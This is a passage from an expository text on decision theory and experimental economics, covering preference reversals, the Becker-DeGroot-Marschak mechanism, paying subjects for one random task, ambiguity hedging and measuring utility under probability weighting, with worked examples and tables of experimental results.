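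The lottery owner Segal describes breaks the reduction rule but satisfies compound independence, which is what Segal meant by the independence axiom. The owner Karni and Safra describe follows the reduction rule but violates independence. Either owner can state a selling price that differs from what the lottery is worth to them, and an experimenter who sees only one price can't tell which rule the owner breaks.

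### People choose one bet and put a higher price on the other

Economists worked out these results because of a puzzle that psychologists had found. In 1968, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, whereas their prices depended mostly on the amounts to win. They predicted that the two kinds of answer would contradict each other for the right pair of bets. One pair that many later experiments used was:

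- **P-bet:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise a loss of $1.
- **$-bet:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Many people chose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet, a pattern called preference reversal. If both answers are truthful, they prefer the P-bet but value it at less money. In the 1971 experiment that paid subjects through the BDM mechanism, 32% of all responses showed this standard reversal and 5% showed the opposite one. When the payoffs were imaginary and subjects stated selling prices, the figures were 43% and 3%. Random mistakes could explain some reversals in both directions, but such a lopsided pattern is harder to explain that way. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers who bet their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

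The economists Grether and Plott tried to eliminate the effect. The abstract of their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid one group a flat $7. For the other group, they picked one answer at random at the end and played it for real. When subjects chose the P-bet, their prices contradicted that choice 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the group with real stakes. To check whether the words "selling price" made people haggle, Grether and Plott asked some subjects instead for the exact amount that was as good as the bet. Reversals were about as common.

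Grether and Plott's conclusion that incentives strengthened the effect depends on the denominator used to calculate reversal rates. Braga recalculated the rates as shares of all choices and found that standard reversals fell slightly with real stakes, from 29% to 26%, while opposite reversals rose from 6% to 8%. The incentives changed which bets people chose, so the rate of standard reversals among those who chose the P-bet could rise even though standard reversals made up a smaller share of all choices. The incentives did not remove the asymmetry between standard and opposite reversals.

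### Can the payment scheme explain the reversals?

If subjects stated their prices truthfully, reversals would mean either that their preferences were intransitive or that their preferences depended on how the experimenter asked. Three articles in the late 1980s offered a less drastic explanation: subjects had transitive preferences, but the payment scheme distorted their answers.

Charles Holt's 1986 article was about the practice of paying subjects for one randomly chosen task. If a subject treats the whole session as one gamble, reduces it to a single-stage lottery and violates independence, she may choose a bet that she would have rejected if it had been the only question. The other two explanations assume that she considers each task separately and that the problem lies in the BDM mechanism.

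Karni and Safra constructed a rank-dependent agent who produces a standard reversal with the classic pair of bets. She values the P-bet at $3.07 and the $-bet at $3.04, so she chooses the P-bet. Her optimal selling prices are $3.43 and $4.33, which make the $-bet look much more valuable. The differences are smaller in Segal's example, which uses a person who doesn't reduce compound lotteries. She values the P-bet at $3.86 and the $-bet at $3.85, but states prices of $3.82 and $3.85. Braga remarks that her utility function was "apparently tailor-made" for the pair.

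These examples prove that a standard reversal needn't reveal intransitive preferences, but they don't explain why most reversals go in the standard direction. The inverse-S agent, whose weighting function comes from actual choices, has the opposite bias when she reduces compound lotteries. She states $3 for a long shot worth $19 and $87 for a near-certain win worth $71. If most people were like her, the BDM mechanism would understate the value of long shots. Even Karni and Safra's agent gives a standard reversal only if she treats the choice and the prices as separate problems. Braga reports that if she combined them into one gamble, she would choose the $-bet and state the higher price for the P-bet.

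### Reversals without the mechanism

Removing the BDM mechanism is a more direct test. In a sense, the early experiments with imaginary payoffs had already removed it, because no offer could affect what subjects received. Standard reversals were common in those experiments. Later experimenters removed the mechanism but kept real payments.

In Cox and Epstein's *Preference Reversals Without the Independence Axiom* (1989), subjects put a value on each of two bets, then played the one they had valued more highly and sold the other to the experimenters for a flat fee. As Collins and James (2015) explain in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, this procedure avoids the multiple random draws of the BDM mechanism. The two valuations amount to a choice between the bets, so someone who gives the higher value to the bet she rejected in a direct choice has made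 opposite choices between the same two bets. A substantial proportion of subjects did this, and Cox and Epstein concluded that the results were inconsistent with both expected utility and its generalisations.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, used prices only to rank bets. Subjects chose one bet from each pair and also stated a price for each bet. A random device then determined whether they would play the bet they had chosen or the one they had priced higher. If the two answers disagreed, the subject had an equal chance of playing either bet. Both kinds of reversal gave this same mixture, so a subject who wanted it had no reason to favour the standard reversal over the opposite one. But 45% of responses were standard reversals and only 4% were the opposite.

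Most of these subjects answered hypothetically. Tversky and colleagues also ran a group in which 15% of subjects played for money, and its results were no different.

Their experiment also separated intransitive preferences from distorted prices. For each pair of bets, the researchers fixed a sum of money and had subjects choose between that sum and each bet. Suppose the sum is $4, and a subject chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices them at $3 and $5. If she takes the $-bet over $4 and $4 over the P-bet, her choices go round in a circle and her preferences are intransitive. If she takes $4 over the $-bet, which she has just priced at $5, she has overpriced it compared with her own choices. There were 620 standard reversals in which the fixed sum lay between the two prices:

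| Pattern of choices | Share of these reversals |
| --- | --- |
| Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| Overpriced the $-bet only | 65.5% |
| Underpriced the P-bet only | 6.1% |
| Did both | 18.4% |

In 84% of these reversals, subjects overpriced the $-bet. The researchers attributed this to people giving more weight to payoffs when they have to answer with a sum of money. They counted a bet as overpriced if the subject's price was too high compared with her choices, so the result doesn't show whether her choices are a better guide to her preferences than her prices.

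People make intransitive, or circular, choices even in experiments without pricing. Loomes and colleagues asked 200 people to choose between each pair of actions in sets of three. The actions resembled a P-bet, a $-bet and, in many of the sets, a sure amount. Ninety-eight people made circular choices only in the direction that matches the standard reversal, and 19 only in the other direction. This fits regret theory, in which satisfaction with an outcome depends partly on what the rejected option would have paid. Paying people for one randomly chosen task can't explain the asymmetry if they reduce compound lotteries, because circular choices in either direction give the same overall lottery.

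The results of the two experiments differ on how much intransitivity matters, which may be partly due to the display. Braga describes later work by Starmer and Sugden in which the circular choices became less common when the display made it harder to compare the two actions event by event. The pie charts in many preference reversal experiments don't make that comparison easy either. Regret theory also can't explain why some people who choose the P-bet price the $-bet above the P-bet's highest possible payoff.

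### Units and mistakes

If people overprice long shots because they answer in money, asking them to answer in probabilities should reduce the overpricing. Braga reports an experiment by Cubitt, Munro and Starmer in which subjects stated what chance of winning £10 was as good as each bet. The two kinds of reversal were about equally common. Collins and James kept the BDM procedure but had subjects state probabilities instead of selling prices, and found fewer reversals than with the usual version. They could explain the remaining reversals with a model of random error in choice.

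Subjects can easily misstate their values under the BDM mechanism because small misstatements cost them little. A risk-neutral owner of the even chance of $100 should state $50. If she states $60, she loses only when the offer is between $50 and $60. This happens 10% of the time, and she then loses $5 on average, so her expected loss is 50 cents. The pessimistic agent who states $25 instead of $38.20 gives up only about a dollar. So even a subject who reduces compound lotteries and violates independence would probably not notice the gain from misstating her value.

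Mistakes can also bias prices in one direction. Someone pricing the classic P-bet can't overstate its value by much, because it pays at most $4, but she can easily overstate the value of a bet that may pay $16. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* examines whether randomness alone could produce the pattern. It reports that experiments eventually contradicted the explanations by Holt, by Karni and Safra, and by others who assumed no randomness. But Collins and James needed the change of units as well as random error to explain preference reversals. They also found that subjects' estimated risk preferences were uncorrelated across tasks, while the estimated amount of randomness in their answers was correlated.

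Subjects can learn to avoid reversals when reversing loses them money. In an experiment that Braga describes, Chu and Chu repeatedly traded with subjects at the prices and preferences they had stated, taking money from anyone whose answers were inconsistent. With the first pair of bets, 29 of 83 subjects reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses before they stopped. By the third pair, nobody reversed. Consistency is easier to teach than truthfulness, though, because subjects can avoid the losses by adjusting either their prices or their choices to fit the other.

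### How to find out whether a price is distorted

The experiments without BDM are strong evidence against Karni and Safra's explanation of preference reversals, because they show that reversals happen for other reasons. They don't refute the theorem, though, so someone who reduces compound lotteries and weights probabilities may still misstate her value when she faces the mechanism.

Safra, Segal and Spivak (1990), in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism and Nonexpected Utility*, derived hypotheses that experimenters could use to test this reading of the mechanism. One simple test is to vary the range of offers. A lottery's certainty equivalent doesn't depend on what a random device might offer for it, so a truthful owner states the same price whatever the range, as long as the range includes that price. If the pessimistic agent reduces compound lotteries, her price changes with the range.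 She states $38.20 for the even chance of $100 when offers run from $0 to $100, but $50 when they run from $0 to $50. In the second case she never sells, even though she would gladly accept a direct offer of $30 for the lottery.

Glenn Harrison halved the range of offers in a preference reversal experiment, and the rate of reversals hardly changed. However, as Braga points out, a lower maximum offer may also reduce the highest prices people state, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect. A cleaner test would vary the likelihood of different offers within a fixed range and check whether stated prices change.

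An analyst who knows how a price is distorted can still learn from it. One of the tests that Safra and colleagues proposed can recover both the utility function and the weighting function of a rank-dependent agent. A single price isn't enough, because an expected utility maximiser whose utility is money to the power 0.72 also states $38.20 for the even chance of $100, and that is its true value to her.

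## Does paying for one randomly chosen task preserve true choices?

An experimenter needs at least two choices from someone to tell whether she shows the common ratio effect, and may need dozens to estimate her weighting function. Most experimenters handle this with random task payment. Subjects answer every question, a die or a computer picks one, and the experimenter pays only for that answer. The BDM mechanism shares a weakness with this scheme and has much the same structure, since it amounts to asking an owner whether she would sell at each possible offer and then acting on one of her answers.

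### Why not pay for every task?

Experimenters pay for one randomly chosen task partly to save money. Paying for forty choices costs about forty times as much as paying for one, unless the experimenter makes the stakes so small that subjects don't care about them.

Paying for every task can also change subjects' choices. If subjects collect their winnings after each task, someone who has just won $100 may take more risk in the next one (a wealth effect). If the experimenter settles all the tasks at the end, subjects can spread their risks across them (a portfolio effect). In an example from Ohio State University, a person who hates risk picks a risky stock over a safe treasury bill every time, because the resulting portfolio of stocks may be quite safe.

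The effect can be large. The expected utility maximiser with square-root utility values an even chance of $100 at $25, so she prefers a sure $40. Suppose she faces this choice ten times, with separate coin tosses, and the experimenter pays for all ten. Ten gambles together are worth about $486 to her and ten sure payments are worth $400, so she gambles every time. An experimenter who read her choices one by one would think that she barely minds risk.

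Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2011), in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, ran two experiments with 710 subjects. One experiment compared six ways of paying for the same choices. They found signs of both a wealth effect and a portfolio effect in the schemes that paid for every task, although several earlier studies had found no significant wealth effect. Paying for one randomly chosen task avoids both effects because each subject receives the outcome of only that task.

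### Holt's objection

Charles Holt objected in 1986 that a subject who treats the whole session as a single gamble has a reason to answer truthfully only if her preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

The inverse-S agent, for example, takes 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000 when that is the only question. Suppose instead that the experimenter honours her choice with probability one quarter and otherwise pays nothing. If she multiplies the probabilities to treat the two stages as a single lottery, she reports preferring the gamble.

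In a real session, the other draws pay something too. If the inverse-S agent would receive 3,000 for certain in the other three quarters of cases, choosing the sure amount guarantees her 3,000. Choosing the gamble leaves her with a 5% chance of nothing and lowers the session's value to about 2,640, so she chooses the sure amount, which is her true preference. Her answer to one question can therefore depend on which other questions the experimenter asks.

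Random payment could even conceal the common ratio effect from an experimenter looking for it. Suppose that the inverse-S agent faces both of the classic choices, and a coin toss determines which one counts. Her true preferences are for the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. If she reduces, the four possible pairs of answers have these values:

| Answer to the first choice | Answer to the second choice | Value of the session |
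| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 for sure | 25% chance of 3,000 | 1,464 |
| 3,000 for sure (true) | 20% chance of 4,000 (true) | 1,608 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 1,671 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 1,683 |

She picks the 4,000 gamble both times because this gives her a 50% chance of winning 4,000 overall. Her answers are consistent with expected utility even though her preferences violate it.

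Cox and colleagues describe a problem for researchers who use random task payment to estimate risk preferences. Some have concluded from the choices they collected that people have curved utility and also weight probabilities. If that is right and subjects reduce the session, the theory no longer guarantees that those choices were truthful. To rely on such data, researchers have to assume that subjects don't reduce, and many appeal to isolation, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in their original version of prospect theory. A subject who isolates decides each task as if it were the only one.

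### What makes random payment truthful

Isolation is sufficient, but so is a weaker property. Azrieli and colleagues assume only statewise monotonicity, which means that a person prefers to submit one set of answers over another if it gives her something at least as good in every task and something better in at least one. She may think about the whole session as long as she never gives up a better outcome in one task for the sake of the overall mixture.

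Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, illustrate the proof with a list of twenty choices between a fixed safe lottery and a risky lottery that improves from row to row. Suppose a subject truly prefers the risky lottery from row 14 onwards, but claims to prefer it only from row 16. If the die picks row 14 or 15 for payment, she receives a lottery she likes less than the one she turned down. If it picks any other row, her false answers make no difference, so lying can only hurt her. The same comparison works for any other set of false answers, and it doesn't require her to maximise expected utility or even to think in terms of probabilities.

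Brown and Healy note that this condition is equivalent to compound independence, so a person who weights probabilities can satisfy it unless she also reduces compound lotteries to simple ones.

Azrieli and colleagues also prove that random task payment is essentially the only truthful scheme when an experimenter assumes nothing beyond monotonicity. Other schemes generally give the subject rewards that weren't options in any single question. If the experimenter pays for two tasks, for example, the subject receives a bundle, and her ranking of single items doesn't determine her ranking of bundles. Someone who prefers an apple to a left shoe, and a pear to a right shoe, may still want the pair of shoes more than the two fruits. Paying for every task is truthful under a different assumption, which Azrieli and colleagues call "no complementarities at the top". It rules out cases like the shoes,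 where the person prefers another bundle to the bundle of her favourites. Under monotonicity alone, the only other truthful schemes are close relatives of random payment, which work when the answers to several questions together always reveal the favourite from a larger set.

The 2018 theorem allows subjects to hold any beliefs about the random draw. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2020), in *Incentives in Experiments with Objective Lotteries*, consider subjects who accept the stated odds of a die or a coin. Under that assumption, a few more payment schemes lead subjects to choose truthfully, but the ones experimenters can use widely still pay for one randomly chosen task.

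An experimenter who asks a single question and pays for the answer doesn't need to assume monotonicity. The subject receives what she picks, so she should pick what she prefers, whether or not she weights probabilities and however she treats compound lotteries. This makes the single question a natural benchmark for testing random payment, although the comparison isn't straightforward.

### Tests that change only the payment

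Suppose one group answers a single question, while another answers twenty, including that one, and is paid for one chosen at random. If the groups answer the shared question differently, the payment scheme may have distorted the second group's answers. But reading the other nineteen questions may also have changed what that group wanted. To separate these effects, Brown and Healy give two groups the same questions in the same format. One group knows in advance which question counts, and the other faces a random draw. They still have to assume that the payment scheme doesn't alter the preferences themselves, which nobody knows how to test independently.

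In Brown and Healy's list, the safe lottery pays $10 or $5 with equal chance, and the risky lottery in row *i* pays $15 if a ball numbered from 1 to 20 comes up *i* or lower. Row 14 offers a 70% chance of $15. Among subjects who saw the whole list and knew that only row 14 counted, 70.0% chose the risky lottery in that row, compared with 51.7% when a die determined which row counted. Each group had 60 people, and the p-value for the difference is 0.041, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

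The inverse-S agent would produce a gap in this direction if she reduced the whole list to one gamble. When only row 14 counts, she chooses the risky lottery, which is worth $8.01 to her, over the safe one, which is worth $7.10. If she judged each row separately, she would switch to the risky lottery at row 12. But if a die picks the row and she reduces the list to one gamble, her best plan is to switch at row 17. Choosing the safe lottery in five more rows raises her chance of getting at least $5 from 91% to 98.5%, and she gives that increase a lot of weight because her weighting function is very steep near certainty.

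The pessimistic agent's answers would hardly change. She would switch at row 14 instead of row 13, and would take the risky lottery in row 14 under both schemes. Even the inverse-S agent's gain from misreporting is worth only about 19 cents, which gives a subject little reason to calculate, so she would have to respond to the overall gamble by instinct.

Brown and Healy suspected that the list encouraged subjects to treat twenty choices as one. They recruited 124 more people and showed them each choice on a separate screen, in random order. This time, 55.6% took the risky lottery when only that choice counted, and 59.0% did so under random payment, a difference that chance could easily explain.

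Three earlier experiments also changed only the payment. In 1991, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden gave four groups of 40 people 22 choices each, with the last two on the same page. Two groups knew which of these two choices counted, and a die decided for the other two groups. In 1998, Starmer and Sugden worked with Robin Cubitt and showed subjects 20 choices on separate screens. Cox and colleagues handed out five choices on separate slips of paper. Brown and Healy collected the results, including some p-values that they calculated from the original data:

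| Experiment | Display | p-values for the effect of random payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starmer and Sugden | Same page | 0.043, 0.356 |
| Brown and Healy | List | 0.041 |
| Brown and Healy | Separate screens | 0.697 |
| Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden | Separate screens | 0.685, 0.120 |
| Cox and colleagues | Separate slips | 0.122, 0.988, 0.397 |

Two of the three tests with a shared display found a significant distortion, and none of the six with separate displays did. This pattern supports Brown and Healy's explanation, but not strongly. Both significant results have p-values close to 0.05, and one rises to 0.051 when Starmer and Sugden pool their two random-payment groups. The distortion can also be significant in one format and insignificant in the other even if the formats don't differ. Directly comparing the distortions in the two formats in Brown and Healy's data gives a p-value of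 about 0.08.

Subjects chose less consistently on separate screens. There, 33% switched to the risky lottery and then back to the safe one at least once, compared with 5% in the list. Four of the 61 people who saw separate screens under random payment took the safe lottery over a certain $15, which nobody did in the list. Other economists had given up on shuffled, separate questions because of such inconsistencies. Brown and Healy reply that a list may only make subjects look consistent, and that the inconsistent choices on separate screens are truthful. That may be true of switches near the point of indifference, where most of them occurred, but turning down $15 for a gamble that pays at most $10 looks more like inattention.

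### Comparing one question with several

Brown and Healy also had 61 people answer row 14 with nothing else on the screen, and 55.7% of them took the risky lottery, close to the 51.7% in the full list with random payment. Comparing only these two groups would have revealed no problem. But 70.0% took the risk when they saw the whole list and only row 14 counted. Seeing the list apparently made the risky option more attractive, and random payment reduced risk-taking by almost the same amount. Earlier experiments that found no difference between one question and many may have missed distortions that cancelled out.

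Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019) gave online workers a choice between a risky lottery and a sure payment, either alone or within a list. Workers chose the lottery more often when the choice was in the list. A rank-dependent agent who reduces compound lotteries could behave this way, just as the inverse-S agent overprices a likely win under the BDM mechanism. But the two groups saw different displays, so the list itself may have changed their preferences.

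The largest differences come from an experiment designed to make one question influence another. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2014), in *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice Problems, the Isolation Hypothesis and Random Incentive Mechanisms*, had 581 subjects at the University of Kiel choose between a sure €4 and an even chance of €10. Some faced only this choice. Others also faced a second choice, and a coin toss determined which one they were paid for. The second choice was between a sure €3 and an even chance of €12 in one version, and between a sure €5 and an even chance of €8 in another. They expected the contrast to make the sure €4 look better in the first version and worse in the second. They then repeated the experiment with all the sure amounts raised by €1.

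The table shows the percentage who took the even chance of €10. Where there are two figures, the order of the questions differed between groups.

| Second choice | Sure amount €4 | Sure amount €5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8 | 31.1 |
| Worse sure amount, better gamble | 51.9, 59.3 | 29.0, 33.9 |
| Better sure amount, worse gamble | 80.6, 78.6 | 52.6, 43.1 |

Four of the eight comparisons with the single question were significant, all in the expected direction, so these subjects did not isolate. Cox and colleagues conclude that random payment failed to elicit true preferences, but Brown and Healy object that the second question may have changed the preferences themselves.

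Probability weighting combined with reduction is also a poor explanation for this pattern. The inverse-S agent values the even chance of €10 at €4.21, so she narrowly prefers it to a sure €4. If she reduces a session that also offers €3 or an even chance of €12 to a single lottery, she takes both gambles, and her original answer doesn't change. If the session instead offers €5 or an even chance of €8, she takes both sure amounts, so her original answer changes. Real subjects instead moved towards the sure €4 when the second choice had the better gamble and hardly moved when it had the better sure amount. I think contrast between the questions explains this result better than Holt's argument does, and contrast would be a problem even if the experimenter could guarantee monotonicity.

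An experiment on reduction also provides some evidence against Holt's argument. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* reports choices from 40 pairs of lotteries. Some pairs contained a simple lottery and a compound one, and others replaced the compound lottery with a simple lottery that had the same overall probabilities. The compound lotteries offered "double or nothing", often only after one result of the first draw, much like the two-coin-toss lottery described earlier.

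The violations of reduction mentioned earlier came only from the group that answered all 40 questions. Another group saw a single pair, and rank-dependent utility described its choices better than expected utility did.

Holt's objection applies to people who reduce compound lotteries and weight probabilities, as the single-question group did. But a subject who reduced the entire session to one lottery couldn't have produced the other group's results. Replacing a compound lottery with its simple equivalent doesn't change the session's overall odds, so she would have no reason to treat the two differently in any of the 40 questions. People who faced many questions may have stopped multiplying probabilities because there were too many to multiply, or the earlier questions may have influenced how they saw the later ones. If they gave up reduction and kept compound independence, random payment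 recorded their preferences accurately, but those preferences differed from those of people who make a single choice.

### Hedging bets on an unknown bag

Random payment causes a different problem when subjects don't know the probabilities. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose a known bag contains one red chip and one blue chip, and an unknown bag contains two chips that may each be either colour. An ambiguity-averse person would rather draw from the known bag whether she is betting on red or on blue. If both preferences are strict, no single estimate of the unknown bag's contents can justify them.

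To observe both preferences, an experimenter has to ask about both colours, and paying for one answer at random then removes the ambiguity. If a fraction *r* of the chips in the unknown bag is red, a person who bets on the unknown bag both times wins with probability

½ × *r* + ½ × (1 − *r*) = ½.

Whichever colour is drawn from the bag, there is an even chance that the bet on that colour is the one that counts, so the unknown fraction doesn't affect the person's overall chance of winning. She can therefore choose the unknown bag for both bets and face no ambiguity, as long as she considers the bets together and combines the two sources of uncertainty.

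Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether people do this. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown bag, so subjects who preferred the known bag had to accept a smaller prize. In the control group, 84 subjects picked a colour and then chose a bag for that colour only, and half chose the known bag. In two other groups of 87, subjects chose a bag for each colour, and the experimenter paid for one of the choices at random. Only 25% and 29% chose the known bag both times. The figures stayed in that range in two further groups who answered six questions instead of two.

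Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects considered their choices together and used the random draw as a hedge, while the other half considered each choice in isolation.

Subjects choosing at random would also produce 50% in the control group and 25% in the others. Baillon and colleagues rule this out because the four possible pairs of answers were far from equally common. In the two-question groups, 72 of the 174 subjects chose the unknown bag twice, whereas only 15 chose the unknown bag for red and the known bag for blue. Occasional mistakes are harder to rule out. A subject in these groups counted as ambiguity averse only if she chose the known bag twice, so one mistake was enough to disqualify her. Across all their individual choices, subjects in these groups picked the known bag 43% of the time, which is not so far below the control group's 50%.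 Some subjects who gave mixed answers probably believed that one colour was more likely, and they would have bet on that colour from the unknown bag in the control group. But if others made mistakes, fewer than half of the ambiguity-averse subjects were hedging.

The simplest proposed fix is to randomly draw the question that will count before subjects answer. Each subject takes a sealed envelope containing that question, then answers both questions before anyone draws a chip. A subject who satisfies monotonicity should reason that her envelope already contains either the red bet or the blue bet, and that she wants the known bag in both cases. One of the two-question groups used this procedure, and the other drew the question last. The difference between them, 29% against 25%, was not significant, so the order of the draws apparently made no difference to the subjects who hedged.

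Some theories of ambiguity suggest going further and filling the unknown bag after the random draw. An ambiguity-averse person may act as though the bag will be filled with the worst contents for her, and if it is filled last, an earlier coin toss offers no protection. In a follow-up study with 215 subjects, Baillon and colleagues filled the bag after subjects had taken their envelopes. The share who revealed ambiguity aversion was still 11 percentage points lower than among people who answered only one question, though the p-value was 0.093. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of the ambiguity-averse subjects were hedging in this study, compared with half in the first. Filling the bag later may have helped, but the pandemic cut the study short and the sample is too small to tell.

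In *Preference for randomization and validity of random incentive system under ambiguity*, Aoyama and Hanaki (2021) propose giving each question its own source of ambiguity. Suppose a bet on red from one urn and a bet on blue from another each count with probability one half. The overall chance of winning is ½ × *r*₁ + ½ × (1 − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the urns' unknown shares of red balls, which don't cancel. In the worst case, the first urn contains no red balls and the second contains only red ones, so the person always loses. Aoyama and Hanaki prove that paying for one random question elicits true choices from people who don't hedge across separate sources. This covers someone who judges each bet by its worst case and treats the urns as unrelated, but may not cover someone who suspects that the urns have similar contents.

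They tested the idea online with 192 students at Osaka University, who faced the same choice twice. Someone with a clear preference should give the same answer both times, so the researchers took differing answers as a sign of untruthful reporting. Using an independent draw for each question did not significantly change how often answers differed. The students' taste for randomising, measured two weeks earlier, did not predict who gave differing answers either.

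This is some evidence that hedging wasn't causing the inconsistent answers, but it is a weak test of the repair. The experimenters made the independent draws from a single urn, replacing the ball each time, so the proportion of red balls was the same for both questions. This meant that *r*₁ equalled *r*₂ and the unknown fraction cancelled exactly as before, so anyone thinking about the urn's contents could still hedge.

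### Paying for everything with one draw

In their 2011 paper, Cox and colleagues devised another scheme for people whose utility equals money, like the two example agents. The experimenter describes every lottery using the same numbered tickets, always assigning better outcomes to lower numbers. At the end, she draws one ticket and pays for every choice according to it.

With 100 tickets, the first classic choice is between 3,000 on every ticket and 4,000 on tickets 1 to 80. The second is between 3,000 on tickets 1 to 25 and 4,000 on tickets 1 to 20. If the inverse-S agent answers truthfully, she chooses the sure 3,000 in the first task and the 4,000 gamble in the second, so she receives 7,000 on tickets 1 to 20 and 3,000 on the rest. This is worth 3,000 + 0.261 × 4,000, or about 4,043, to her, which equals the sum of the two lotteries' separate values. Taking the 4,000 gamble both times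 would be worth about 3,470. Because all the lotteries rank the tickets in the same order, their rank-dependent values add up, and she does best by choosing the better lottery in each task.

The scheme fails when utility is curved, because each payment then changes what a further payment is worth. Random payment has the opposite limitation for people who reduce compound lotteries, since it works with curved utility but not with probability weighting. Cox and colleagues knew of no scheme for several tasks that was truthful for people who reduce compound lotteries and have both curved utility and probability weighting. Data must therefore show which scheme distorts these people's answers less, and theirs suggested that one of the new schemes might be less biased than random payment.

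An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking each person one question, but then she cannot observe two choices by the same person. To test for the common ratio effect, she has to compare different people and assume that people, or at least those with the same observable characteristics, have similar preferences. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* warns that, because people plausibly differ so much, such tests need far larger samples than most experiments have.

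The existing single-question results complicate the evidence for violations of expected utility. According to Cox and colleagues, most experiments on the common ratio and common consequence effects had used hypothetical payoffs or random payment. When Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden gave each subject one real choice, they found no significant common ratio effect. In a pilot study by John Conlisk, subjects showed the Allais pattern with hypothetical payoffs but not when each made one choice for real money. Holt's argument can't easily account for these results, because the inverse-S agent who reduces the session shows no common ratio effect under random payment but does show one when she faces a single question.

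## How can utility be measured when probabilities are weighted?

An analyst must still convert truthful answers into utilities, and the usual methods assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In the standard gamble, the analyst sets the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1. She then asks what probability p of getting $100, and otherwise nothing, would be exactly as good as getting an amount x for sure. If the agent maximises expected utility, u(x) = p, so the analyst records p as the utility of x.

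For someone who weights probabilities, the same answer means that u(x) = w(p). The inverse-S agent finds $18.60 as good as a 10% chance of $100, $42.10 as good as a 50% chance and $60.70 as good as an 80% chance. The analyst records utilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 for these amounts, but the true values are 0.186, 0.421 and 0.607. She would conclude that the agent seeks risk with small sums and avoids it with large ones, although the agent's utility is linear.

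This matters most in medicine, where analysts calculate quality-adjusted life-years by multiplying years of life by the utility of the patient's health. Suppose a patient finds life with chronic pain as good as a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. The standard gamble gives her condition a utility of 0.9, so ten years of it count as nine healthy years. If she weights probabilities like the inverse-S agent, those ten years should count as 7.1. In *Probability Weighting and Utility Curvature in QALY-Based Decision Making*, Bleichrodt, van Rijn and Johannesson found that correcting the standard gamble for probability weighting made the resulting life-years more consistent with people's own preferences. This finding doesn't settle whether corrected utilities should guide decisions.

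### Why single-prize lotteries are not enough

To make such a correction, the analyst has to know w. She can't learn it from choices among single-prize lotteries, however many she observes.

Let u(0) = 0. Someone with rank-dependent utility prefers a chance p of x to a chance q of y when

w(p) u(x) > w(q) u(y).

Raising both sides to the same positive power c doesn't change which is larger, so a second person with weighting function w^c and utility function u^c makes the same choices. Her weighting function still rises from 0 to 1 and her utility still rises with money, so both functions are valid. Taking square roots turns the pessimistic agent's p² and x into p and √x, which is why that agent ranks single-prize lotteries exactly as the expected utility maximiser with square-root utility does.

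Raising the inverse-S agent's decision weights to a power never makes them all equal the probabilities, so her choices do reveal that she violates expected utility. But those choices fit two descriptions equally well: linear utility with a weight of 0.42 on an even chance, and square-root utility with a weight of 0.65.

Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues (2013), in *Compound invariance implies prospect theory for simple prospects*, prove that, apart from the choice of units, this joint power is the only ambiguity. It affects a popular formula by Drazen Prelec,

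w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

Raising w to the power c multiplies β by c and leaves α unchanged, so single-prize choices determine α but not β. Tversky and Kahneman's formula has only one parameter, and raising one of its curves to a power other than 1 never produces another. Fitting the formula therefore gives a unique answer, but only because the analyst has assumed it.

Lotteries with two positive prizes remove the ambiguity, because the worse prize has weight 1 − w(p), and raising w to a power doesn't raise 1 − w to the same power. An even chance of $100 or $36 is worth $52 to the pessimistic agent and $64 to the expected utility maximiser with square-root utility, so only the pessimistic agent would accept a sure $60 instead.

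### The tradeoff method

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe use lotteries to measure utility without knowing the probability weighting function w. Their tradeoff method builds a list of amounts equally spaced in utility.

1. The analyst picks two fixed reference amounts, say $4 and $9, and a larger starting amount, say $16.
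2. She asks which amount X makes an even chance of X or $4 as good as an even chance of $16 or $9. The answer is x₁.
3. She replaces the $16 by x₁ and asks the same question again. The answer is x₂.
4. She continues until the list covers the range she wants.

In each question, the respondent gives up $5 in the bad case and says how much more she needs in the good case to make up for it. The inverse-S agent gives the better prize a weight of 0.421 and the worse one 0.579. She therefore needs 5 × 0.579/0.421, or about $6.90, each time.

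| Respondent | Start | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse-S agent | 16 | 22.9 | 29.8 | 36.7 | 43.5 |
| Pessimistic agent | 16 | 31 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| Expected utility, square-root utility | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 |

The first two people's answers rise in equal steps, which correctly shows that their utility is linear. The third person's answers rise by 9, 11, 13 and 15, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

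To see why the weight drops out, write w for the weight of the better prize. The first two answers mean that

w [u(x₁) − u(16)] = (1 − w) [u(9) − u(4)]

w [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w) [u(9) − u(4)].

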